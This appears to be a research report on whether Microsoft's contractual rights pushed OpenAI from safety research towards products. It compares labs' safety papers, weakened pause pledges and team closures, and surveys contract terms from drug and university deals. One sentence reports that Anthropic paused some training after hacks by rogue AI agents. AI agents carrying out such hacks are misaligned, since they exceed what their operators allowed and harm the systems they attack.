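Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". Miller's *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026) reports that several other witnesses denied that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. One of them, Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team until it closed,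 resigned that summer.

Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, suggested that the deals had left OpenAI's non-profit with plenty of money for its mission. The non-profit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion. Jackson asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's side had hired, whether a lack of money was stopping OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job.

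A larger budget can make up for a smaller share, but only if the money reaches the research. OpenAI received $10 billion from Microsoft in the same year it began refusing the Superalignment team's requests.

The court did not decide who was right about OpenAI's priorities, because the jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury reached its verdict on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged breach of its charitable mission. Microsoft welcomed the decision and said it remained committed to its work with OpenAI.

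### Did priorities change when Microsoft's rights did?

If Microsoft's rights pulled OpenAI towards products, the pull should have become stronger when the rights widened in 2020 and 2023, and weaker when they narrowed in April 2026. TNW (2026) gives dates for the closure of three safety teams, which can be set beside the changes in Microsoft's rights:

| Period | Microsoft's rights | Events at the two companies |
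|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Exclusive licence to GPT-3, then a second investment | The companies set up joint safety reviews |
| 2022 | No announced change | Microsoft tests early GPT-4 in India; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January–July 2023 | Much broader exclusive licence | OpenAI forms the Superalignment team |
| May–October 2024 | No announced change | OpenAI closes the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams |
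| October–December 2025 | Narrower in some ways, longer-lasting in others | Altman declares a "code red" over ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | No announced change | OpenAI closes the Mission Alignment team |
| April 2026 | No longer exclusive | The heads of OpenAI for Science and Sora announce their departures |
| July–August 2026 | No announced change | OpenAI reorganises its safety teams; the heads of safety and ethics leave |

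There is too little evidence to test the change in 2020, because most staff accounts concern later years. Until 2024, OpenAI's standard exit agreement also barred departing employees from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, and he valued the shares he stood to lose at about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and promised to drop the clause. Still, some people who saw the early effects of Microsoft's rights may have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

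The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Fortune (2023) wrote that the January agreement effectively gave Microsoft control of OpenAI until the investment had paid off. Yet six months later OpenAI announced its largest commitment to safety research so far, and in November its board could still dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI had also begun to turn towards products before the agreement, when it released ChatGPT.

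OpenAI closed its first two safety teams 16 and 21 months after the January agreement. The agreement could still have influenced the closures, since research budgets can change slowly, and one source said the Superalignment team was short of computing power from the beginning. But both closures came within a year of the board crisis, which is at least as good an explanation.

After the April 2026 change, OpenAI kept losing research and safety leaders, and there is no sign that it moved resources back to long-term work. But it has had less than a year to do so, and it still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Its planned share listing also gives it a new reason to focus on sales.

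The prediction for April is also uncertain, because OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company and may earn more from each one. Loosening Microsoft's exclusive rights could therefore have pushed OpenAI further towards products, even if partnering with Microsoft had originally pushed it the same way.

Competition explains the timing better than Microsoft's rights do. The best-documented shift towards ChatGPT took place around the end of 2025, just after OpenAI had won more freedom from Microsoft and just as Google's new model overtook OpenAI's. But Microsoft's money and computing power arrived along with its rights, and supported much of the growth that turned OpenAI into a company with products to defend. Dates alone can't separate the effect of the rights from the effect of the money and computing power.

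OpenAI's internal records could provide stronger evidence. Because the company reviews its computing budget every quarter, it should know how much each team requested and received before and after each agreement. If safety teams' share of computing began to fall between January and November 2023, that would suggest the new agreement with Microsoft was the cause, while a decline that began only after November would suggest it was the board crisis. Records of the "major decisions" in which Microsoft had a right to take part could show whether Microsoft ever argued for or against a line of research.

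## Do AI labs with other partners, or none, behave differently?

OpenAI shifted towards products while Microsoft held broad rights over its work, but its competitors were also catching up and its sales were growing. Other labs faced similar competition with different partners. If a partner's rights were the main cause of OpenAI's shift, labs with weaker partners, or none, should have kept more of their effort on safety and basic research.

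The best public comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology counts the labs' technical safety papers and has outside experts grade them:

| Lab | Who sells its models | Papers, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic and several cloud partners | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | C+ |
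| OpenAI | OpenAI and Microsoft, with other cloud companies from 2026 | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Its owner, Google | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | C |
| Meta | Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | D+ |
| xAI | xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

The ranking does not follow the strength of partners' rights. Google owns DeepMind outright, yet DeepMind published more safety papers than OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had no outside partner with comparable rights and published no safety papers. The founders' aims fit the ranking better, since Anthropic told the institute that it began as "a safety research lab". But a ranking can't show whether a partner changed a lab, because the labs differed from the start.

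### Anthropic

Anthropic's cloud partners sell its models but have no exclusive rights to them. Under this arrangement, Anthropic's output of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei added that no incident had prompted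 the delay. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had paused some training earlier in the autumn after hacks by AI agents.

Cloud companies that sell Claude would normally want the next model sooner, so the delay suggests that they either could not stop it or did not try. However, Anthropic's current models stayed on sale, so its partners lost nothing immediately. Anthropic could also afford to wait. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had begun selling shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion. Biotechnology firms with more cash kept more control over their work, and the same may be true of Anthropic. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were short of money.

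Anthropic eased its safety policy in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the new version, Anthropic commits to a delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

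On 18 November, the day before the share sale, a group including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They blamed the company's own ambitions and did not mention its cloud partners.

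The signatories also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice. If so, Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish safety research, so a long list of papers doesn't prove that it is resisting commercial pressure. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes doesn't.

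### Four companies that weakened the same promise

Anthropic was not the only lab to retreat from a promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of each company's safety policy and found similar changes at three others:

- OpenAI once promised to release only models that it rated as medium risk or lower after safeguards. Its April 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
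- Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" in some circumstances. Its next version made a hold one possible response, and the latest versions contain no such commitment.
- Meta replaced an instruction to stop developing a model at the highest risk level with "Develop with Mitigations".

Microsoft had broad rights to OpenAI's technology, Google owned DeepMind, Anthropic had several partners, and Meta had no outside partner of this kind. Competition can explain a change at all four labs, but a single partner's contract can't. Both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote policies that take competitors' behaviour into account.

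These promises concern when a lab trains or releases a model, though, not what its researchers study. A lab could drop its promise to pause and still hire more safety researchers, as Anthropic's record suggests.

### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. Google needs no licence to sell what DeepMind discovers, and it can also set the lab's budget and choose its leaders. The founders wanted more independence. According to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, whose account is described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they secured a $1 billion pledge to leave Google, and lawyers and bankers pressed the company for three years to let them go.

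For years Google let DeepMind do research with no obvious product, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that teams working on Gemini, Google's commercial model, then had more access to resources than research teams. In Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), a former engineer says that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

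In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The restrictions particularly affected papers that could reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

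Any lab in a close race has a reason to hide its best techniques, whoever owns it. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies in general keeping research private that they might once have shared. Withholding a paper about a product's weaknesses is more worrying for safety research, because such papers help others find and fix the same faults. But a lab that sells its own products would have the same motive to withhold one, even without an owner or a partner.

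The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper during the preceding year. Some went to Gemini projects, but others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent. Zeki Data, a company that tracks researchers' careers, found that DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science while losing language-model specialists to competitors. Neither finding fits the idea that Google has simply turned DeepMind's scientists into product developers.

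Its safety research has become more practical too. In December 2025 the team that studies the inner workings of models said it would put less effort into fully reverse-engineering them and more into methods it could test on specific tasks. The team cited faster progress in AI and its field's mixed results. Its stated goal was still to make advanced AI go well, not to improve Gemini.

In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day management of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who said the change shifted power to Google's California headquarters. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. DeepMind had also lost a safety researcher, Alex Turner,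 who resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

Google owned DeepMind throughout this period, so ownership alone can't explain why the lab changed after 2022. Competition explains the timing better. But ownership probably made the change easier, since Google could merge two labs and move their resources on its own, whereas Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's agreement. A partner may leave its rights largely unused for years and then use them when a competitor threatens its business. If so, a study of years without such a threat would underestimate how much those rights matter.

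### Labs without an outside partner

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in its basic research group, FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Meta had no outside partner to satisfy. But FAIR, like DeepMind, belongs to a company that wants products, so the cuts could equally support the view that a commercial owner puts basic research at risk.

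xAI is a better test of a lab without a partner, and its record on safety is poor. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the graders had to rely on public material, and some of its staff may do safety work that it never publishes. Still, a lab can evidently neglect safety research without any partner pushing it to.

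A lab that sells nothing would be more informative, because neither a partner's payments nor its own sales would pull it towards products. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent AI. The index does not cover it, and too little is public about its research to compare it with the others. It still had to compete for staff, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* notes that it lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025.

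### How the measures work

The institute's count of papers began as a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch project. The count covers technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, such as research on interpreting models or testing them for dangerous abilities. It leaves out papers on making models more capable.

The institute set the grades by averaging scores from seven experts, who reviewed evidence on 37 indicators. Only two indicators concern safety research itself. Others cover topics such as whistleblower protection, watermarks and military use, so a lab could raise its grade without doing more safety research. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic even though the panel had ranked Anthropic first. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

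In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke measured safety's share of the published output of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had an AI model classify each by its title. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site with many safety posts. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's share might have fallen simply because its product teams had become more vocal.

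Anthropic's safety papers could have increased in number while falling as a share of its work, because the company grew so fast. According to Zeki's figures, which Nolan reports, research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If those rates held from 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's staff grew more than sixfold while its safety papers grew less than threefold:

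| Lab | Growth in staff | Change in safety papers | Change in safety papers per researcher or engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.4 times | 7 to 20 | −55% |
| DeepMind | 1.6 times | 13 to 9 | −57% |
| OpenAI | 3.9 times | 2 to 9 | +16% |

On this measure, OpenAI was the only one of the three labs whose safety papers kept pace with its staff, although its outside partner had the broadest rights. Critics of Microsoft's rights would expect the opposite. But one more OpenAI paper in 2023 would have turned its 16% rise in safety papers relative to staff into a 23% fall.

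### Why papers are a poor guide to effort

OpenAI published more safety papers in 2024 than in any other year on the institute's list, and closed two of its safety teams that same year. Papers appear months or years after the work begins, so the count can keep rising after a lab has started to cut back.

The share of a lab's papers on each topic is even less reliable, because labs seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes a paper on every safety project but on only 10 of the capabilities projects. Half of its papers will be about safety, although safety is a tenth of its work. If competition then leads it to publish only 5 capabilities papers, the safety share will rise to two-thirds even though no one has changed projects.

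Publication rules can also distort the count of safety papers. DeepMind's count fell from 11 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, the year of its reported restrictions. Its researchers may have done less safety work, or done just as much and published less of it. Each paper also counts the same whether it took two people a month or a large team a year.

Comparisons between labs also depend on what counts as safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from leading companies and universities, about one in eight, as work on safety or reliability. Customers pay for reliability, so a partner's influence could increase work in this broad category while reducing research that might delay a product.

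Staff numbers would be more useful, but labs rarely disclose them. The institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five that answered, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that team worked on the safety of current products. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that everyone in the industry focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

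### What can so few labs show?

A lab can cut basic research without an outside partner, as Meta did. A lab owned entirely by the company that sells its work can still publish safety research, as DeepMind does. But comparing these labs can't establish how much research a partner's rights displace.

With five labs, even a perfect result would be weak evidence. Suppose one lab's partner gained new rights and that lab's safety research then fell by more than any other lab's. If the rights had no effect and the labs were otherwise alike, that lab would still have a one-in-five chance of having the largest fall.

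The labs also affect one another because they share investors, cloud suppliers and a small pool of researchers. Zeki found that a quarter of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic. If ten safety researchers leave one lab for another, the gap in safety staff between the two grows by twenty, although the total amount of safety research may stay the same.

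### A study that could settle it

A better study would use the labs' internal records to compare staff and computing power by research area before and after a partner's rights changed. It would need quarterly figures for at least two years before and two years after the change, since budgets move slowly and a trend may have begun before the contract. It should separate safety work that improves a product from safety work that could delay one. The people sorting the projects should not know when the rights changed, so that their expectations can't influence the result.

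The other labs would show how competition affected research priorities over the same period. Suppose safety research fell from 10% to 7% of computing power at a lab whose partner gained rights, and from 10% to 8% at labs whose partners did not. The new rights might then account for one percentage point of the first lab's drop, and pressures common to all the labs for the other two. The study should report amounts of computing power as well as shares.

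Choosing which change in a partner's rights to study is harder, because a lab's plans can influence the terms it negotiates. A change scheduled years in advance partly avoids this problem. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, for example, runs until 2032. If OpenAI's research priorities shifted then, while those of other labs did not, the end of the licence would be a likely cause. But OpenAI might adjust its priorities before then, or the companies might rewrite the contract again.

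Outsiders could do part of this study now. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and engineering jobs at ten companies, and outsiders could use the same method to follow safety researchers from year to year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would show what kinds of researchers each was trying to hire.

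Computing power is much harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much each lab uses for research and for serving customers, as *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts DeepMind's total at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That range is too wide to detect a shift of a few percentage points towards or away from safety research.

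The missing figures would have to come from the labs, or from a regulator with the power to demand them. Anthropic has disclosed that it moved more than 100 people towards alignment work. A hundred people would be a fifth of a research staff of 500 but a twentieth of a staff of 2,000, so the disclosure would be much more useful if Anthropic also published how many people worked in each area before and after the move.

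## Which contract terms have protected research in drug and university deals?

AI labs publish too little to show which contract terms would protect their research, but drug companies and universities have used such terms for decades. Most studies of these terms examine how often companies agree to them or whether a court will enforce them, and few measure whether the research continued.

### A licence limited to named products or fields

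A broad licence gives the partner a claim on whatever the lab finds, so the lab gains less from work outside the partner's business. A narrow licence covers a particular molecule, disease or technology and leaves the lab the rights to everything else. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, a lab that keeps its other results does broader research.

A narrow licence that leaves room for broader research gives the partner a less valuable product, so the partner is likely to pay less or ask for more power elsewhere in the deal. Edwards, who analysed biotechnology alliances established between 1981 and 2000, lists scope as one of four features that generally determine how the two sides divide a deal's value, along with the stage of development, the supply of the product and the market opportunity.

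Most of the company agreements that the NIH collected in the 1990s were narrow, but no study seems to have compared what labs with narrow and broad licences went on to research. The boundaries of a field can also be unclear, as Alkermes and Cortex found when they went to court over neurological uses.

### Getting a dropped project back

A reversion right protects a project if the partner stops work. Under a template from the Milken Institute (2020), a company that receives research funding gives the funder an "Interruption License" when the contract is signed. If development stops, the funder can send a notice, and the company has thirty days to choose one of the contract's options. Because this is agreed at the start, the funder doesn't have to negotiate with a company that has already lost interest.

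Patents alone may not be enough to restart a project. A new investor will want the trial data, and making more of the drug can take many months. A good clause therefore also covers data, materials and correspondence with regulators. The partner may ask for a royalty in return, especially if it has paid for expensive trials.

Häussler found that the right to keep developing a technology after an alliance ends was among the five most contested of the 15 rights she studied. Companies evidently value this right, although she did not follow projects after their partners left.

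Without such a clause, a lab may have no recourse. *Shirking, sharing risk and shelving* (Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby, 2009) describes an antibody that Johns Hopkins University licensed to Becton Dickinson. The company invested in it and then left the business of making treatments. In 1997 another company, CellPro, asked the NIH to take the licence back. American law lets the government do this with federally funded inventions if the licensee makes no reasonable effort to bring them to market, but the government had never used this power when Dechenaux and colleagues wrote.

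### Fees that make shelving expensive

A university can also charge a licensee an annual fee until the product goes on sale. Dechenaux and colleagues model how such fees affect companies that meant to develop the invention but have lost interest, and companies that took the licence to keep the invention off the market.

Suppose a finished product would earn $100 million and cost $30 million to launch. A licensee that is keen to launch it expects to make $70 million. A licensee that has found a better use for its staff will not pay for the launch, but it keeps the licence because there is a 10% chance that the product will succeed without further investment. That chance is worth $10 million, so this licensee will return the licence if the fee for keeping it is slightly above $10 million. The keen licensee will pay the fee and still expect to make almost $60 million.

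If the chance were 50%, the fee would have to exceed $50 million. The keen licensee would then have less than $20 million to cover its earlier research and might refuse the deal. This protection also has drawbacks for the university. Licensees that expect a large fee later will offer less at the start, and the university has to find a new licensee whenever one gives up.

These fees do little to stop a company that wants to block the invention, because if it does no work, the project never reaches the stage at which they are due. A high upfront fee keeps such companies out if blocking is worth less to them than the invention is worth to a keen licensee. If blocking is worth more, the best contract in the model can be the opposite one, with no upfront fee and large payments once the technology works. The blocker signs, does nothing and reports a failure, and the university then takes the licence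 back and offers it to someone else.

For example, suppose half of all inventions work when a company tries to develop them, and one licensee in five is a blocker. After a reported failure, there is a one-in-three chance that the first company never tried, which may be enough to interest a second company. The invention's chance of reaching the market is 40% if the university can license it only once and 48% if the university can license it a second time.

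The power to take the licence back is essential to this contract, but the lack of an upfront fee would be a problem for a small biotechnology firm. Unlike a university, a firm that signs because it is short of cash often cannot wait for its money.

Dechenaux and colleagues also draw on a survey of 62 American university licensing offices. At 89% of the offices, licences often or almost always included annual payments. In answers to open questions, 19% said they used these payments to make licensees put in reasonable effort, and another 18% said they had trouble with shelving despite their best efforts to prevent it. When they had to end a licence, 78% of the offices said it was because the licensee had not paid or had not met its development duties. Dechenaux and colleagues still call it an open question whether the payments deter shelving.

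### A duty to keep developing

A diligence obligation lets the research firm enforce a standard of effort while the partner still holds the rights. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, explains that the standard can be based on industry custom or on the characteristics of a particular company. Contracts occasionally add a timetable, which is easier to check than a promise of effort, but an unexpected delay could put either side in breach.

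One of the strongest tests of such a duty involves surgical robots. In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health for $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's robots reached ten milestones. Auris was wary because J&J was developing its own robot, Verb, which could compete with Auris's iPlatform.

Auris therefore negotiated an unusually strong clause, which appears in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). J&J had to put as much effort into getting the robots approved as it usually put into its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential. It could consider ten factors, including safety, competition and expected profit. But it could not act with intent to avoid a milestone payment, or consider the cost of the payments when making business decisions.

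Fried Frank's *M&A/PE Quarterly, September 2024* (2024) calls this kind of duty "inward-facing" because it compares the buyer's efforts with those it makes for its own products. Alexion's contract instead compared it with similar companies. An inward-facing duty may protect little if the buyer neglects its own products. In this case the comparison was demanding, because the staff of the J&J orthopaedic robot used as the benchmark had tight deadlines and cash bonuses for quick approvals.

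Within days of completing the purchase, J&J set iPlatform against Verb in a contest called Project Manhattan. Over 25 days, eight surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on both robots, and Auris took more than 80 people off their planned work to prepare. iPlatform won. J&J then moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the project and combined the two machines, although it forecast that this would delay the launch by a year. Within a year, every engineer on iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. J&J ended the project by the end of 2021 without submitting the robot for approval.

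In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that J&J had broken its promise, most blatantly by making iPlatform compete with Verb and then merging the two. The judge, Lori Will, found that J&J knew this would delay iPlatform and saw a benefit in not having to pay the milestones.

To set the damages, Will multiplied each missed iPlatform payment by the probability, estimated at the time of the sale, that it would come due. The first payment came to 75% of $400 million and the other five together came to 80% of $750 million, for a total of $900 million. She added about $61 million for fraud, because J&J had described a milestone for Auris's other robot as almost certain while concealing that a patient had died in a related study. With interest, the award came to more than $1 billion.

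On appeal in January 2026, the Supreme Court removed the $300 million for the first milestone and upheld the rest of the damages. The contract had tied the first milestone payment to a particular type of American approval, and regulators later required a different type for new surgical robots. The court held that both sides could have foreseen this risk and that the contract had placed it on Auris's shareholders. If the contract had allowed for another type of approval, the shareholders might have kept the $300 million. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented them, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

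The duty was enforceable, but enforcing it did not save the robot. The damages went to former shareholders, and Will wrote that the robots' "transformative potential" was "irretrievably lost". The case took more than five years, with 78 days of depositions and a ten-day trial, which a small research firm might not be able to afford. The damages may deter future buyers from breaching such duties, though there is no evidence of that yet. Auris had also sold itself outright, whereas a firm in an alliance can combine a diligence duty with a reversion right, so that a breach returns the project as well as money.

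### Sharing development and sales

A research firm that helps run the trials and sell the drug keeps staff who know how to continue the work if its partner leaves. Paying a share of the cost also gives the firm less reason to push a weak drug into trials. Galapagos kept such a role in its deal with Gilead.

The firm doesn't have to commit at the start. Slides from Seton Hall Law School suggest rights to join or leave later, particularly in early-stage collaborations. They also list the terms the contract must then settle, including the price of joining, any penalty for leaving, and how each side's share of costs and revenue would change.

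The main drawback of sharing development is the expense. Half of an average Phase 3 trial would cost about $155 million, which the firm could otherwise spend on new research. A firm with its own sales staff also has more reason to work on products they can sell. Sharing development may therefore protect a particular drug while drawing the firm further away from basic research. This effect would be hard to measure, because the firms that can afford to share costs usually have enough money to resist a partner anyway.

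### Limiting the casting vote

Some contracts limit the subjects on which a partner has the deciding vote when a joint steering committee splits evenly. A partner with that vote on every subject could redirect the research whenever the two sides disagreed.

Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from what appears to be a manufacturing deal. The chief executive of the biotechnology company Xencor settles disputes about the product or the process for making it, but not about the manufacturer's plant or production schedule. Xencor also can't impose new costs on the manufacturer. A research alliance could use the same structure, with the lab deciding what to study and the partner deciding how to run late-stage trials and sell the drug.

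In the Association of Strategic Alliance Professionals' *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle*, a speaker named Mullen offers three other ways to break a deadlock. The companies can assign the final say by phase of development, take turns, or defer to whichever has more expertise. Dividing decisions by phase suits a lab that wants to control its early research. Taking turns is riskier, because the partner could end a line of research when its turn came.

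*Hybrid administrative interfaces* (Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues, 2024) examines when drug alliances give authority to these committees and when they let one company take a disputed decision back. Companies were more likely to delegate decisions when they needed to coordinate their work, and more likely to let authority revert to one side when a deadlock would be costly. This suggests that a partner will insist on the final say over expensive late trials but may give way on early research, where a delay costs less. The study does not show whether these terms protect research.

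Devarakonda and Reuer found in *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations* that committees also help knowledge flow between partners in an alliance. This should help the joint project, but a lab may have to tell its partner more about its next ideas than it would like.

### Guaranteed funding for a fixed term

A lab that could lose its funding at any time has a reason to avoid slow or uncertain projects. A funding guarantee removes that threat for a few years. Full guarantees are rare, since the partners that Robinson and Stuart studied all invested in stages.

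Of the terms here, secure funding has the best evidence that it changes research, although that evidence comes from a charity, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Its scientists could change direction freely, and the benefits still took years to appear. A three-year guarantee from a partner that picks the projects might achieve much less.

Some companies make multi-year commitments. According to the slides *Negotiating Collaborative Healthcare Research Agreements*, Gilead gave Yale $40 million over the first four years of a cancer research programme and received the first option to license its inventions. Novartis also had a five-year deal with Berkeley.

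A funding guarantee can be affordable because early research costs much less than trials. Suppose a partner promises $4 million a year for three years, or $12 million in total. Without the guarantee, if it had an even chance of leaving after each year, it would spend $7 million on average, so the guarantee adds $5 million to its expected spending. The lab might have to accept that much less elsewhere in the deal. The partner could still decide separately whether to pay for each trial, which would cost tens of millions.

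A lab that hopes for a renewal has reason to please its partner in the final year of the term. The parties could reduce this pressure by deciding on renewal well before the funding ends.

### Freedom to publish after a short review

A partner's power to block papers can discourage scientists from studying some questions, so a typical compromise only lets the partner review a paper before the lab submits it. The partner might have 45 days, for example, to apply for a patent and ask the lab to remove its confidential information. After that, the lab can publish whether or not the partner likes the findings.

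Many drug contracts already leave the lab free to publish, since most partners in Lerner and Merges's sample had no right to block papers. The Berkeley students reported that Novartis did not interfere with their papers. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because Novartis may have found nothing it wanted to stop.

Publishing gives competitors useful information, as Ciba-Geigy complained. But a lab may have to pay scientists more if they can't publish.

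### Why firms often go without these terms

Bargaining power is part of the reason. Auris had plenty of money and could have stayed independent, so J&J had to offer strong promises to persuade it to sell. ALZA was nearly out of cash and had no such leverage over Ciba-Geigy.

A rich lab may still struggle to get these terms, because many of them make it easier to spend the partner's money on something else. *Agency and Strategic Contracts*, by Guo, Hua and Jiang, models a lab that can work on its partner's project or look for discoveries outside the contract. If other companies might bid for those discoveries, the lab has more reason to neglect the partner's project. The partner then has to offer a larger reward for success, and it won't fund the project if that reward is too large.

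A right of first refusal gives the lab less reason to leave the agreed project for other work. It lets the partner match any outside offer for the lab's other discoveries, which lowers what the lab can expect to earn from them. Suppose the lab would expect to earn $10 million from an outside discovery without this right, but $6 million with it. If the lab is equally likely to succeed at either kind of work, the partner can keep it on the agreed project with a reward of $6 million instead of $10 million.

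Guo and colleagues found that drug contracts with a right of first refusal were less likely to let the partner terminate without cause, which suggests that companies use one right in place of the other. A lab that most wants secure funding could therefore offer first refusal in exchange for a promise not to terminate without cause. But the right should cover a limited field, since first refusal on everything is close to what Sandoz wanted from Scripps. Naming the staff who will work on the partner's project, as some contracts do, may reassure the partner without giving it any claim on the lab's other work.

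### Ranking the terms

The terms below are ordered by the strength of the evidence that they protect research, strongest first. Terms rank low because nobody has tested them well, and they could still be effective.

| Term | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed funding | Careful comparison of scientists with and without long, flexible support | Tested, but with a charity as the funder |
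| Freedom to publish | Students' accounts from Berkeley | Partly tested |
| Diligence duty | Court rulings against J&J and Alexion | Enforceable, but both projects ended |
| Annual fees | A model, and a survey in which some universities still reported shelving | Common but largely untested |
| Reversion right | A model in which taking a licence back makes a product more likely | Common but untested |
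| Narrow licence | A model in which labs that own their other results do broader research | Common but untested |
| Limited casting vote | Studies of when companies share or take back authority | Committees are common, but the limit is untested |
| Shared development and sales | Individual deals, such as Gilead's with Galapagos | Untested |

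## Which terms could protect safety and basic research at an AI lab?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried protections that drug companies and universities seldom use. OpenAI kept its most advanced future technology out of Microsoft's licence, and both labs gave some powers to bodies that ordinary shareholders do not control. None of their published terms guarantees researchers a budget.

### The AGI clause

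Microsoft's early agreements covered only what OpenAI developed before it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said its non-profit board would decide when that had happened. The board could then have kept AGI off the market, or used it only for research, and Microsoft would have had no right to sell it.

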